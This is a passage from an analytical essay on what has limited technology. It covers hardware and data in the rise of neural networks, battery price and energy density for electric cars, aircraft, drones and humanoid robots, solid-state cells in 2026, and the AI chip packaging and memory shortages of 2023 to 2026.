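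In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested the value of newer techniques by rebuilding LeCun's 1989 network. With the original number of images, he used modern training methods to cut its error rate from about 4.1% to 1.6%, although he also trained it for longer. A researcher with these methods in 1989 would have had a much better digit reader, but nothing close to AlexNet.

Between the two networks, the number of training images rose about 165-fold and hardware speed about 700,000-fold. These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to work out how much each factor contributed, but they make it hard to believe that better techniques alone could have made AlexNet possible in 1990. Most plausibly, computing power was the main constraint for most of the period, and data and techniques became nearly as important after about 2006, when GPUs started to make large experiments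 affordable. Faster hardware also helped researchers find better techniques by letting them test an idea in days instead of months.

### The hardware lottery

Moravec thought that AI as a whole lacked computing power, while Hooker argues that the type of hardware available decides which ideas succeed. In her terms, an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits existing hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Until the 1990s the winner was symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as logical rules and worked well in the programming languages LISP and Prolog. Engineers built special machines for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but too few people bought them to pay for new versions. GPUs survived because video game players paid for their development.

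Part of her technical explanation is too simple. She writes that ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying matrices, the main operation in a neural network, because data has to pass through a narrow channel to memory. But multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes about 2 billion operations on only 3 million numbers, counting the result, so a good program can keep a block of these numbers in the cache and use each one many times. GPUs were probably better at this work mainly because they had far more arithmetic units, and partly because they had higher bandwidth.

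Hooker's best evidence that hardware can hold back an idea concerns capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but their unusual operations are very slow on GPUs and on chips made for standard neural networks. This shows that hardware can hinder unconventional research, but not that capsule networks would have succeeded on other hardware. Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to test.

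*First Tragedy, then Parse (2023)* points out that researchers can also help design hardware and prepare algorithms for machines that are not yet widely available. After 2012, Google and other companies designed chips specifically for neural networks, which had by then proved their commercial value. Researchers with a competing method now have to match neural networks on hardware built for those networks, or persuade someone to spend years and tens of millions of dollars on a different chip.

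## Electric cars, drones, aircraft and robots since 2010

Laptop designers could wait for chips that needed less energy. Vehicle designers save less this way, because moving a heavy object through air takes energy however good its electronics are. Even so, between 2010 and 2026 lithium-ion batteries came to power a large part of the car market and made small drones an everyday product, while aircraft with more than a few seats still could not fly far on them. These machines use similar cells, but each needs a different price and energy density before batteries become practical, so the same slow improvement can open one market decades before another.

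### Cars and the price of batteries

The 2008 Tesla Roadster could travel 244 miles on a charge, using a 53 kWh battery that weighed about 450 kg. Batteries already stored enough energy per kilogram for a useful electric car, but the Roadster cost around $100,000, which few drivers could afford.

Battery prices then fell steeply. Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up* reports an average pack price of $117 per kWh in 2026, from the research firm BloombergNEF. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) puts this 92% below the 2010 level after inflation, which implies about $1,460 per kWh in 2010. A 60 kWh battery for a family car would have cost about $88,000 at that price, and costs about $6,200 at the 2026 average for electric cars, $104 per kWh. The energy density of the best cells would only have doubled over the same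 16 years if it had kept growing at 4.3% a year.

Ziegler and Trancik also combined price and energy density in one measure, dividing each year's price per kWh by the energy density of the best cells in Wh/L. A cell that costs half as much per kWh and takes up half the space is four times better on this measure. Lithium-ion cells improved by 17% a year when measured this way, compared with 13% for price alone. The measure gives price and volume equal weight because Ziegler and Trancik had no survey of what buyers wanted. That weighting might well suit a phone maker, but 13% better describes the improvement for the owner of a grid battery on cheap land.

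They also suggested that batteries for stationary storage could get cheaper faster, because they stay in one place. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) fits this. Storage pack prices fell 45% in 2025 to $70 per kWh, below car pack prices for the first time. But Chinese makers with spare factory capacity were also undercutting each other, and storage pack prices rose 23% in 2026.

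The battery chemistry that car makers chose suggests that price held back most electric cars more than weight did. Lithium iron phosphate stores less energy per kilogram than cathodes made with nickel, manganese and cobalt, but it is much cheaper. Its packs averaged $81 per kWh in 2025, against $128 for packs with the other cathodes, according to BloombergNEF. By 2024 it made up nearly half the battery capacity in new electric cars worldwide. If weight had been the tighter limit, car makers would have paid for the lighter cells. Price and energy density are not fully separate, though. Denser cells need less foil and casing per kWh, which accounts for part of the fall in price.

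Sales rose as prices fell. According to the International Energy Agency, electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, made up about 4% of new cars sold worldwide in 2020 and more than 20% in 2024. The share was roughly a quarter in 2025. In 2024 it was nearly half in China but only about a tenth in the United States. Battery packs cost $88 per kWh in China in 2026 and $145 in North America. The difference, about $3,400 on a 60 kWh battery, is too small to explain the whole gap in sales. Chinese subsidies, cheap American petrol and US tariffs on Chinese cars probably explain much of the rest.

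The average battery price rose 5% in 2026, only the second rise since 2010, although BloombergNEF had expected a fall. Kothari attributes the rise to demand for stationary storage, including at AI data centres, and to American tariffs and Chinese tax changes. Car pack prices rose by only 2%. DonanımHaber's *Küresel batarya fiyatları 2026'da yükseldi* reports that BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027, and gives an average cell price of $78 per kWh.

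Ziegler and Trancik showed that simple projections from the price data in previous studies put the date when cells would reach $75 per kWh (in 2018 dollars) anywhere between 2009 and 2027. The $78 figure for 2026 is roughly $60 in 2018 dollars, so prices did fall below $75 within that range, but an 18-year range would have been little help to a company deciding when to build a car factory.

### Aircraft and energy per kilogram

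A car's wheels carry its weight, but an aircraft uses energy all the time just to stay up. In level flight, lift equals weight, and drag equals weight divided by the lift-to-drag ratio, *L/D*. The energy needed for a flight is drag times distance. Setting it equal to the useful energy in the battery gives

range = (*e* ÷ *g*) × (*L/D*) × *η* × (battery mass ÷ total mass),

where *e* is the battery's energy density by mass, *g* is gravity (9.81 m/s²), and *η* is the share of the battery's energy that goes into pushing the aircraft forward. A battery at 250 Wh/kg holds 900,000 joules per kilogram. With a lift-to-drag ratio of 17, an efficiency of 0.85 and a battery that makes up 30% of the total mass,

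range = 900,000 ÷ 9.81 × 17 × 0.85 × 0.3 ≈ 398,000 metres,

or about 400 km.

American rules for flying on instruments require a plane to reach its destination with enough energy for another 45 minutes of flight. At 300 km/h that is 225 km, which leaves about 175 km of the 400 km range for the trip itself. The casing and cooling of a battery pack also add weight. If they reduce the energy density from 250 Wh/kg to 200, the usable range falls to less than 100 km.

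Because of the reserve, usable range grows faster than the battery's energy density. Going from 250 to 500 Wh/kg doubles the range before reserves to about 800 km, but more than triples the usable range, from 175 to 570 km. To fly 1,000 km with the reserve intact, the same aircraft would need about 770 Wh/kg. Getting there from 250 Wh/kg would take 27 years at 4.3% a year, and it would need a different chemistry, since the theoretical limit for graphite and cobalt oxide is 376 Wh/kg.

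Jet fuel holds about 11,900 Wh/kg, 48 times as much as this battery. If the engine turns 35% of that energy into useful work, the advantage falls to about 20 times. But an aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, while a battery weighs the same when it is empty. Allowing for this weight loss, an aircraft with the same lift-to-drag ratio and 30% of its take-off mass in fuel could fly about 9,300 km.

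Designers can extend the range by giving the battery a larger share of the aircraft's mass. At 45%, the range before reserves rises to about 600 km, but the structure, passengers and luggage have to fit within the remaining 55%. Elysian, a Dutch company, has proposed a 90-seat battery aircraft with a range of 800 km, a figure that depends on a large battery share and on better cells than today's.

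The electric aircraft that companies have flown are small, and most fly short distances. In 2020 European regulators certified the Pipistrel Velis Electro, a two-seat trainer that can fly for about 50 minutes plus a reserve. In 2023 Chinese regulators certified EHang's two-seat air taxi, which has a range of about 30 km. In June 2025 the American company Beta Technologies flew a pilot and four passengers about 130 km into New York's Kennedy airport. The company had earlier flown more than 600 km on one charge in a test.

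Larger electric aircraft projects have struggled. Eviation's nine-passenger Alice flew for eight minutes in 2022, and the company laid off most of its staff in early 2025. Heart Aerospace first planned a 19-seat aircraft that would fly 400 km on batteries. In 2022 it replaced this with a 30-seat design that would fly 200 km on batteries and use generators for longer trips. The Italian manufacturer Tecnam shelved its nine-passenger electric aircraft in 2023 because the battery would wear out after a few hundred flights. A commuter aircraft earns money by flying several times a day, so its battery must last for many flights as well as store enough energy for each one.

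### Small drones

Small drones have a similar weight problem, but their owners often need only a short flight. DJI's Mavic 3, a camera drone from 2021, weighs 895 grams, including a 336-gram battery. The battery stores 77 Wh, or about 230 Wh/kg. DJI rates the drone at 46 minutes in still air, which implies an average power of 100 watts. In practice, wind and the need to land with some charge left shorten the flight. DJI's first Phantom, from 2013, flew for 10 to 15 minutes.

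Fitting a bigger battery helps surprisingly little. For a given set of rotors, the power needed to hover rises with the total mass to the power of 1.5, so

flight time ∝ *b* ÷ (*b* + *r*)^1.5,

where *b* is the mass of the battery and *r* is the mass of everything else. Doubling the Mavic's battery would make it fly only about 24% longer. Flight time peaks when the battery weighs twice as much as the rest of the drone, and even then the gain is only 30%. A battery of the same weight with twice the energy density would double the flight time. Energy density is therefore the binding constraint on how long a hovering drone can stay up.

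Drone operators mostly work around the limits of batteries. A photographer carries spares, and some companies use automatic stations that recharge a drone or change its battery after it lands. A drone that watches one place can draw power through a cable from the ground, and makers rate some of these drones to fly for a day or more. Delivery companies can use drones with wings, which need much less power than rotors to stay up. Zipline's winged drones can deliver medical supplies to places about 80 km away and return.

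Short flight times have not prevented a large market for drones. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16 million drones in 2025 and that output was doubling every 33 months. Production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a camera, began in small workshops, and the war in Ukraine raised it to over 2 million a year. Many of these drones fly only one way, so they need no energy for a return flight. Denain and Rivière expect propellers, and possibly chips, to limit drone output before batteries do.

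### Humanoid robots

A humanoid robot uses less power standing still than a drone does hovering. Unitree rates its G1 robot at about two hours per charge. Figure, an American company, rates its third model at five hours on a 2.3 kWh battery, which implies an average of 460 watts. These are makers' ratings, and battery life depends heavily on the work the robot does. In a half marathon in Beijing in April 2025, the winning robot, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes and needed three battery changes, so each battery lasted about 40 minutes on average.

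A walking robot that draws 460 watts needs 3.7 kWh for an eight-hour shift. Cells storing 250 Wh/kg would weigh about 15 kg, some 6 kg more than those in a 2.3 kWh battery. The extra weight would make walking harder but wouldn't rule out a full shift.

Factories can also let robots stop to charge. A robot that runs for two hours and then charges for one is working two thirds of the time, so its owner needs 50% more robots than if they never stopped. If swapping the battery takes three minutes instead, the robot works 98% of the time. The Chinese company UBTech has shown a robot that swaps its own battery in about that time. A robot that never leaves its workstation can run from a cable, as most industrial arms already do.

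To estimate how many robots manufacturers can build, Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each component by the number that one robot needs. The lowest result is the ceiling on yearly robot production. They assumed that robots could have the entire supply, which is generous, since other industries use the same parts.

| Component | Humanoids a year that world output could supply |
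|---|---|
| Planetary or cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |
| Batteries, at 2.3 kWh per robot | about 870 million |

The battery figure comes from their estimate that the world makes 2 billion kWh of batteries a year. A million humanoid robots would use only about 0.1% of this.

Reducers are the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each robot in the estimate uses six planetary and four cycloidal reducers. Makers produce about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 robots. Models with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers, so fewer robots could be built. But reducers do not require the extreme precision of chip making, and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière think output could reach twice its current level by 2028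 and four times by 2030 without a sudden rise in demand. That would be enough for roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year.

Building a new factory adds a further delay of at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in Western countries.

None of these limits mattered much in 2025, when manufacturers built only about 16,000 humanoids. Output was doubling every six months, and at that pace it would reach 500,000 in about two and a half years. But Denain and Rivière doubt the trend is reliable, because most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity and most of the robots could do little useful work. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Agility Robotics expected to ship "hundreds" of its Digit robots in 2025, although its factory could build more than 10,000. With so much unused capacity, the main limit on output was probably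 what the robots could do. Better batteries would make existing humanoids more convenient to use but wouldn't enable them to do new tasks.

### Solid-state cells in late 2026

A solid-state cell replaces the liquid electrolyte with a ceramic, glass or polymer. Engineers hope the solid layer will block the lithium needles that made early lithium-metal batteries dangerous, letting them use lithium metal instead of graphite. With a cobalt oxide cathode, switching from graphite to lithium metal raises the theoretical limit by about a third. "Semi-solid" cells keep some liquid or gel, though companies often blur the difference between these and solid-state cells in their announcements.

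| Cell | Energy density | Who measured it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut Lab V1.5 | 409 Wh/kg | VTT, a Finnish research institute | No plan for mass production |
| ProLogium | 381 Wh/kg | TÜV Rheinland, a testing company | About 0.5 GWh a year, made in Taiwan |
| Factorial, semi-solid | about 375 Wh/kg | Stellantis, a car maker and investor | First car due in late 2027 |
| CATL, all-solid | 500 Wh/kg (target) | None published | Pilot production |

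The highest measured figure, 409 Wh/kg, is also the hardest to interpret. In January 2026, *Verge Motorcycles makes history* (Duggan, 2026) announced that customers could now buy motorcycles with solid-state batteries from the Finnish-Estonian company Donut Lab. Eight months later, *Donut Lab hits 409 Wh/kg in battery lab test* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the battery was still not in any production vehicle. *U-sväng för Donut Battery* (Evertiq, 2026) explains that VTT tested a special version optimised for energy, at a current that takes ten hours to empty the cell. A drone empties its battery in less than an hour, and cells usually deliver less energy when drained that fast. Donut Lab's chief executive said the company would mass-produce a different generation, for which it had published no test data.

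The VTT result also does not establish what kind of cell was tested. TechSpot's *Experts say Donut Lab's "breakthrough" solid-state battery is just ordinary lithium-ion* (2026) reports that outside specialists judged the battery to be ordinary lithium-ion from the voltage curves in earlier VTT tests. They put the earlier cell at about 300 Wh/kg, according to laopinionline.ar's *Motos eléctricas con baterías de estado sólido*. Donut Lab had claimed up to 100,000 charging cycles, but the 409 Wh/kg test ran for only two cycles, and none of the published tests measured how long the battery lasts.

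ProLogium is further along in production. In *China wants solid-state batteries in use by 2030*, Popa (2026) reports that the Taiwanese company makes 6,000 packs a year and rates its cells roughly 30% above those in most electric cars. Its output is only about one four-thousandth of the world's battery production. A French plant that it began building in February 2026 should add 0.8 GWh in 2028 and reach 12 GWh by 2032.

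Factorial's semi-solid cells lasted more than 600 cycles in Stellantis's tests and charged from 15 to 90% in 18 minutes, according to GSMinfo's *Шість із десяти найбільших автовиробників світу тепер працюють із Factorial*. In a car that travels 500 km per charge, 600 cycles come to 300,000 km, enough for most owners. A commuter aircraft that used a full charge on each of six daily flights would reach 600 cycles in 100 days. The cells could therefore wear out too quickly for an aircraft, even though it needs their energy density more than a car does.

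A Mercedes test car with Factorial cells drove 1,205 km from Stuttgart to Malmö without recharging in September 2025. Its engineers had fitted 25% more usable energy into a pack of similar size and weight, but had to add pneumatic devices to keep pressure on the cells as they swell and shrink. The first model due on sale with Factorial cells is the Karma Kaveya, a luxury coupé with over 1,000 horsepower, whose buyers can presumably afford an expensive battery.

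Semi-solid batteries have already reached ordinary buyers. Benchmark's *Will 2027 be the year of the solid-state electric vehicle battery?* says several Chinese companies launched cars at the end of 2024 with semi-solid batteries that use conventional anodes. Recurrent's *Where do Solid State Batteries Stand in 2026* gives an energy density of 350 to 360 Wh/kg for semi-solid cells in production, though this is weaker evidence than an independent test.

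The main difficulty with solid-state batteries now seems to be manufacturing. Hawkins (2026), in *Solid-State Production Timelines*, compared the claims of Toyota, QuantumScape, Samsung SDI, Solid Power and Factorial with what each had demonstrated by September 2026. All five had working cells in a laboratory or test vehicle, but none had a gigafactory-scale line making them for sale. Kothari, in *Solid-State Cells Can Make The U.S. Competitive In Batteries Again*, also says the cells are extremely hard to make in large numbers without defects.

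Size may matter so much because each added ampere-hour is another chance for a fatal defect. If that chance were 1% per ampere-hour, 99% of 1 Ah cells would work, but only 82% of 20 Ah cells and 37% of 100 Ah cells. The 1% is invented, but the pattern fits LG Energy Solution's expectation, reported by Popa, that solid-state batteries will reach smartphones a decade before cars.

Makers have disclosed little about price. According to Recurrent, Nissan is aiming for $75 per kWh by 2028. That would be below the average price of ordinary cells in 2026, an ambitious target for a product not yet in mass production.

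Companies have often missed their target dates for launching solid-state batteries. In 2017 Toyota was aiming for the early 2020s, but UA.News' *CATL plans small-scale solid-state battery output in 2027* now gives 2027 or 2028 for its first car with the batteries. QuantumScape, an American start-up, planned in 2020 to begin commercial production in 2024, but Hively (2026), in *Honda has a new partner for the advancement of solid-state battery technology*, gives 2027 for production with QuantumScape. Some dates have held so far. Fraunhofer ISI's *Solid-state batteries for electric vehicles*, an earlier survey, listed Samsung SDI for 2027, and the company still plans mass production in the second half of that year.

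Other targets are bolder. The Chinese car maker Chery claimed a 600 Wh/kg prototype and planned a mass rollout in 2027, according to EVXL's *Toyota Promises 40-Year Solid-State EV Batteries By 2028* (2025). CATL, the world's largest battery maker, is more cautious. Johnson (2026), in *CATL pushes ahead with 20 Ah solid-state EV batteries*, reports its move to larger pilot cells in October. CATL plans limited output in 2027 and mass production around 2030. The Chinese government wants the first large-scale use by 2030. In June CATL's chairman, Robin Zeng, rated the technology four on a scale where nine means ready for vehicle production. He thought it very unlikely that a million cars would have such batteries before 2030.

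Toyota's past delays provide a rough way to adjust its latest launch date. If "the early 2020s" meant 2022, the target moved back by five or six years over nine years, or about 0.6 years per year. In late 2026, the planned launch was still about a year and a half away. If that wait continues to shrink by only 0.4 years per year, the car will arrive in about four years, around 2030. One company's delays are weak evidence, and solving the manufacturing problem could end them suddenly, but the estimate agrees with CATL's date for mass production.

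## Shortages of AI chips and memory, 2023 to 2026

The graphics cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 were ones anyone could buy in a shop. By 2023 AI companies wanted hundreds of thousands of specialised descendants of those cards and couldn't get enough. Over the next three years the part of the chip that limited supply changed, and by late 2026 a shortage of memory was also hurting phone and laptop makers.

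### What an AI chip is made of

An AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one package. The logic die, in the middle, does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it supply the data, and each stack is built from eight or more thin memory chips. Advanced packaging joins the logic die to the stacks. In the usual process, called CoWoS, they sit on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, Nvidia's H100 has six stacks around its processor, but the standard versions use only five.

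Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of their logic dies and does the packaging. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the HBM. As Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains, production can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps.

This is the minimum rule again. A designer with 1,000 logic dies, packaging for 900 chips and 4,000 memory stacks can make

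H100s = min(1,000, 900, 4,000 ÷ 5) = 800.

The other 200 dies have to wait, because HBM can't be added to a finished chip. Designers have also been increasing the memory in each chip. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 in its older H200, so the same supply of memory goes into about half as many chips, though each one is faster. A designer could use less memory per chip, but the processor would then spend more time waiting for data, which is the old memory wall problem.

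### The graphics processor shortage of 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies rushed to buy chips for similar systems. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 57,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2023 and 422,000 in the fourth. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to $47.5 billion in the next, according to Epoch AI's summary of its accounts. Buyers still had to queue for H100s, even though the supply grew more than sevenfold during 2023, whereas the wartime shortages that Rosenberg described occurred because an enemy had cut off the supply.

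Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in September 2023 that packaging was the limit. TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs, and he expected the shortage to last about a year and a half. Factories process many chips or interposers at once on silicon discs called wafers. Trade estimates collected by Epoch AI show TSMC's packaging capacity growing nearly fivefold in two years. They put it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025.

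### How the limit moved from packaging to memory

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates the share of the world's supply of each chip component that went to the four big American designers in 2024 and 2025. A companion analysis by Epoch AI breaks down their spending on components.

| Part | Share of world supply used by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon | Share of their component costs, early 2024 | Late 2025 |
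|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | nearly all in early 2025, then 80–85% | 19% | 15% |
| HBM | nearly all in the second half of 2025 | 52% | 63% |
| Logic dies | about 11% | 14% | 13% |

In late 2024 and early 2025, chip designers who wanted to make more chips had to wait for TSMC to add packaging lines. The shortage eased during 2025, so Liu's forecast was about right.

HBM became harder to get as the packaging shortage eased. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the machines, which they probably wouldn't have done if they could have bought enough HBM elsewhere. The four designers' share of the supply also jumped in the first quarter of 2025 and kept climbing, but this is weaker evidence of a shortage because a buyer's share can grow without anyone else going short. Part of the jump came from the loss of other customers. Samsung shipped an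 estimated 7 million stacks to China in December 2024 alone, and new American export controls then closed most of that market, which left more HBM for American buyers.

The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. These figures cover only the chips, not networking, cooling or buildings. They are estimates, because companies don't publish what they pay for each part. If every cost in the calculation were at an extreme of its likely range, HBM's share of the spending could have been as high as 62% in early 2024 or as low as 54% in late 2025. The growth in total spending is therefore more certain than the change in HBM's share.

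Logic wafers were a less strict limit than HBM because phones, PCs and networking equipment used most of them. The four designers could have doubled their use of wafers by outbidding other buyers for about one in eight of their wafers, but they could not have doubled their use of HBM at any price until manufacturers built more factories. Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years, as Nvidia's new Rubin chips move to a more advanced process and AI takes a larger share of the wafers.

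AI chip designers could also afford higher prices than other buyers. Nvidia took in $111.0 billion from computing products between February and October 2025, about twice what all four designers spent on components in the whole year. If HBM had doubled in price, Nvidia would have lost some of its profit margin. The maker of a cheap phone has little margin to lose, so when memory prices rise, it has to raise the phone's price or put less memory in it.

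### The memory shortage in late 2026

HBM is a kind of DRAM, the main memory in computers and phones, and the same three companies dominate both markets. Micron says HBM takes three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM of the same capacity, according to *Smartphone and laptop prices are rising. Here's why they won't stop* (2026), an article in the American opinion outlet Blaze Media. Suppose a maker turns 100 wafers into 100 units of ordinary DRAM. If it moves 30 of the wafers to HBM, it makes 70 units of ordinary DRAM and 10 of HBM. Total output falls by 20%, although the maker processes as many wafers as before.

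Most large buyers pay contract prices, which they negotiate every quarter. The research company TrendForce estimated that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45 to 50% in the last quarter of 2025 and forecast another rise of 55 to 60% for the first quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026). Together, these rises would more than double the price in six months. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a smaller forecast rise of 10 to 15% for the fourth quarter of 2026.

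TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise more slowly in each half of 2027, ending at 0 to 5% a quarter, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*. Its four quarterly ranges compound to a rise of 8 to 31% over the year. Counterpoint, another research company, thinks prices will stabilise around the middle of 2027, so neither company expects memory to become cheap again soon.

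Phone and computer makers are less and less able to absorb these costs. 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*, a Taiwanese article on TrendForce's forecast, reports that phone production keeps shrinking and that PC brands are fitting smaller drives in their mainstream models. The supply of DRAM for PCs may fall in 2027 as makers shift more capacity to servers. Older types of memory have also become more expensive, which affects networking and industrial equipment, according to Han's *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices* (2026).

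Memory makers expect the shortage to last. Blaze Media reports that Micron expects tight supply beyond 2027, and that customers have claimed all the DRAM and flash storage SK Hynix can make in the coming year. But the makers profit when buyers fear a shortage. If a company ships 10% less memory at a price 20% higher, its revenue rises by 8%. The DRAM industry's revenue reached $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 24.5% in three months, according to Megaobzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*. Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices in the United States. The present shortage could have arisen without a secret agreement, because each maker earns more by serving AI customers.

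The most alarming and least well supported claim comes from Han (2026), *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, which cites unnamed industry sources who expect the leading makers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30 to 50% for the next two to three quarters. Cutting total production that much would mean leaving much of their capacity idle at a time of record prices, so the figure more likely refers to the supply they will release to ordinary buyers.

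Contracts are better evidence of what customers expect than statements are. Micron has signed 16 long-term agreements, worth $100 billion in future sales, that include minimum prices and cash deposits. Customers who expected prices to collapse next year would be unlikely to accept a minimum price. However, some current demand may be temporary. PC makers are still buying heavily because they expect tight supply in 2027, and they could stop suddenly once they feel sure of getting enough.

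### Why new supply takes years

Dan Kim, chief strategy officer of the research company TechInsights, told a seminar at South Korea's parliament in September 2026 that expanding a factory takes more than three years (박, 2026, *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다"*). Micron's next factory in Idaho should produce its first wafers in mid-2027 and another there in late 2028, while its New York factory will not start until after 2030. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend 800 trillion won, more than $500 billion, on four factories in the south-west of South Korea, where the government hopes to have the industrial site ready within five years.

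Buying an existing factory saves only some of this time, because the buyer still has to install and adjust its own equipment. In January 2026 Micron agreed to pay $1.8 billion for a factory in Taiwan. XTB's broker note *Micron and the Unprecedented Memory Shortage. What It Means for the Market?* (2026) forecast no effect on supply until the second half of 2027.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC and the memory makers all depend on these machines, so a rush to build factories would lengthen the wait for ASML's machines.

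Memory makers also have good reason to be cautious. The industry suffered from weak demand and overproduction in 2022, according to Világgazdaság's *Milliárdok mennek AI-chipekre, mégsem készül elég* (2026). In 2023 Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won and SK Hynix nearly 8 trillion, together around $17 billion. A company that approves a factory in late 2026 is betting on the price of memory in 2030, and its rivals, seeing the same high prices, may make the same bet. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) lists overcapacity among the risks for this reason. Minimum prices and deposits shift part of the risk to customers, which should make the companies more willing to build.

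China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT, is also expanding. TechInsights expects it to concentrate on ordinary DRAM for now, which could ease the shortage for phone and PC makers before it helps anyone who needs HBM. However, CXMT sells almost nothing in North America.

The shortage is therefore mainly due to how long it takes to expand production. Spending ten times as much would have bought very little extra HBM in 2026, but it could buy a great deal more in 2030.

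### Whether the shortages slowed AI

In October 2026 Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips had been doubling about every nine months since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* measures this capacity in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s.

Growth had been faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold a year. The slowdown coincided with the packaging and memory shortages, but growth would probably have slowed anyway, because 2023 began from a small base with a sudden rush of orders. Juniewicz and You saw signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these weren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Some designers still grew very quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a 65% rise in shipments of Google's chips between the second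 and third quarters of 2026, during the memory shortage.

The computing power of the leading AI companies grew faster than the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, or about fourfold a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so they could grow by taking a larger share. Epoch AI points out that their share can't keep rising indefinitely. If their computing power grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, a share of 25% would become 50% in about a year and a half. After that, chip factories' output would limit them much more directly.

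Expensive memory also reduces the computing power that a given budget buys. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total spending rises by half. On these figures, for every $100 they spend in 2026, $53 goes to things other than memory, and in 2027 that $53 would fall to $48 even though the total would rise to $150. The companies are unlikely to spend less on processors and buildings in the middle of a boom, so the 68% may well be too high. Even so, estimates of growth in computing power that are based on capital spending should first subtract the rise in memory prices.

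### Whether demand is outrunning supply

A company's supply of chips can grow quickly and still fall short of customer demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a May 2026 newsletter by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, compares the supply of model output with the demand for it. It measures both in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

For supply, they imagined that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 were running one openly available model, Kimi K2.6. A model first reads the whole question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time. For each token the chips have to fetch the model's weights, 500 gigabytes of them, from HBM, along with a record of each user's conversation. Fetching the weights once can serve many users together. For *B* users sharing a rack of 72 GB200 chips,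 each with a question of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, the ideal time in milliseconds is about

time = max(1.5 × *B*, 869 + 0.5 × *B*).

The first term is the arithmetic and the second is the memory traffic. With 100 users, the memory traffic takes 919 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 150, so the processors are mostly idle. At about 870 users the two times are equal, and adding users no longer raises the rack's output. With questions of 25,000 tokens, the two are equal at about 130 users. Whether memory traffic or arithmetic limits a chip can therefore depend on what people ask it to do.

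Emberson and Sevilla then corrected the model with data from 111 real test runs. They estimated that the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with short prompts, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens, a length that coding sessions can easily reach. They projected that this supply would grow about 3.4 times a year. The number of tokens that Google processes, and an outside estimate for all providers, had both been growing about tenfold a year. At those rates, demand would catch up in about two years even if supply started at ten times demand.

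Both demand figures count tokens that companies actually produced, which weakens the comparison. Production can't grow tenfold a year for long on a supply that grows 3.4-fold, unless companies have idle chips or switch to smaller and more efficient models. So the tenfold growth partly reflects how well companies adapted. Emberson and Sevilla acknowledge that they don't know which models produced the tokens, and that prices changed over the period.

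Supply may also have grown faster than projected. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes a November 2026 finding that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both increases are still well below tenfold.

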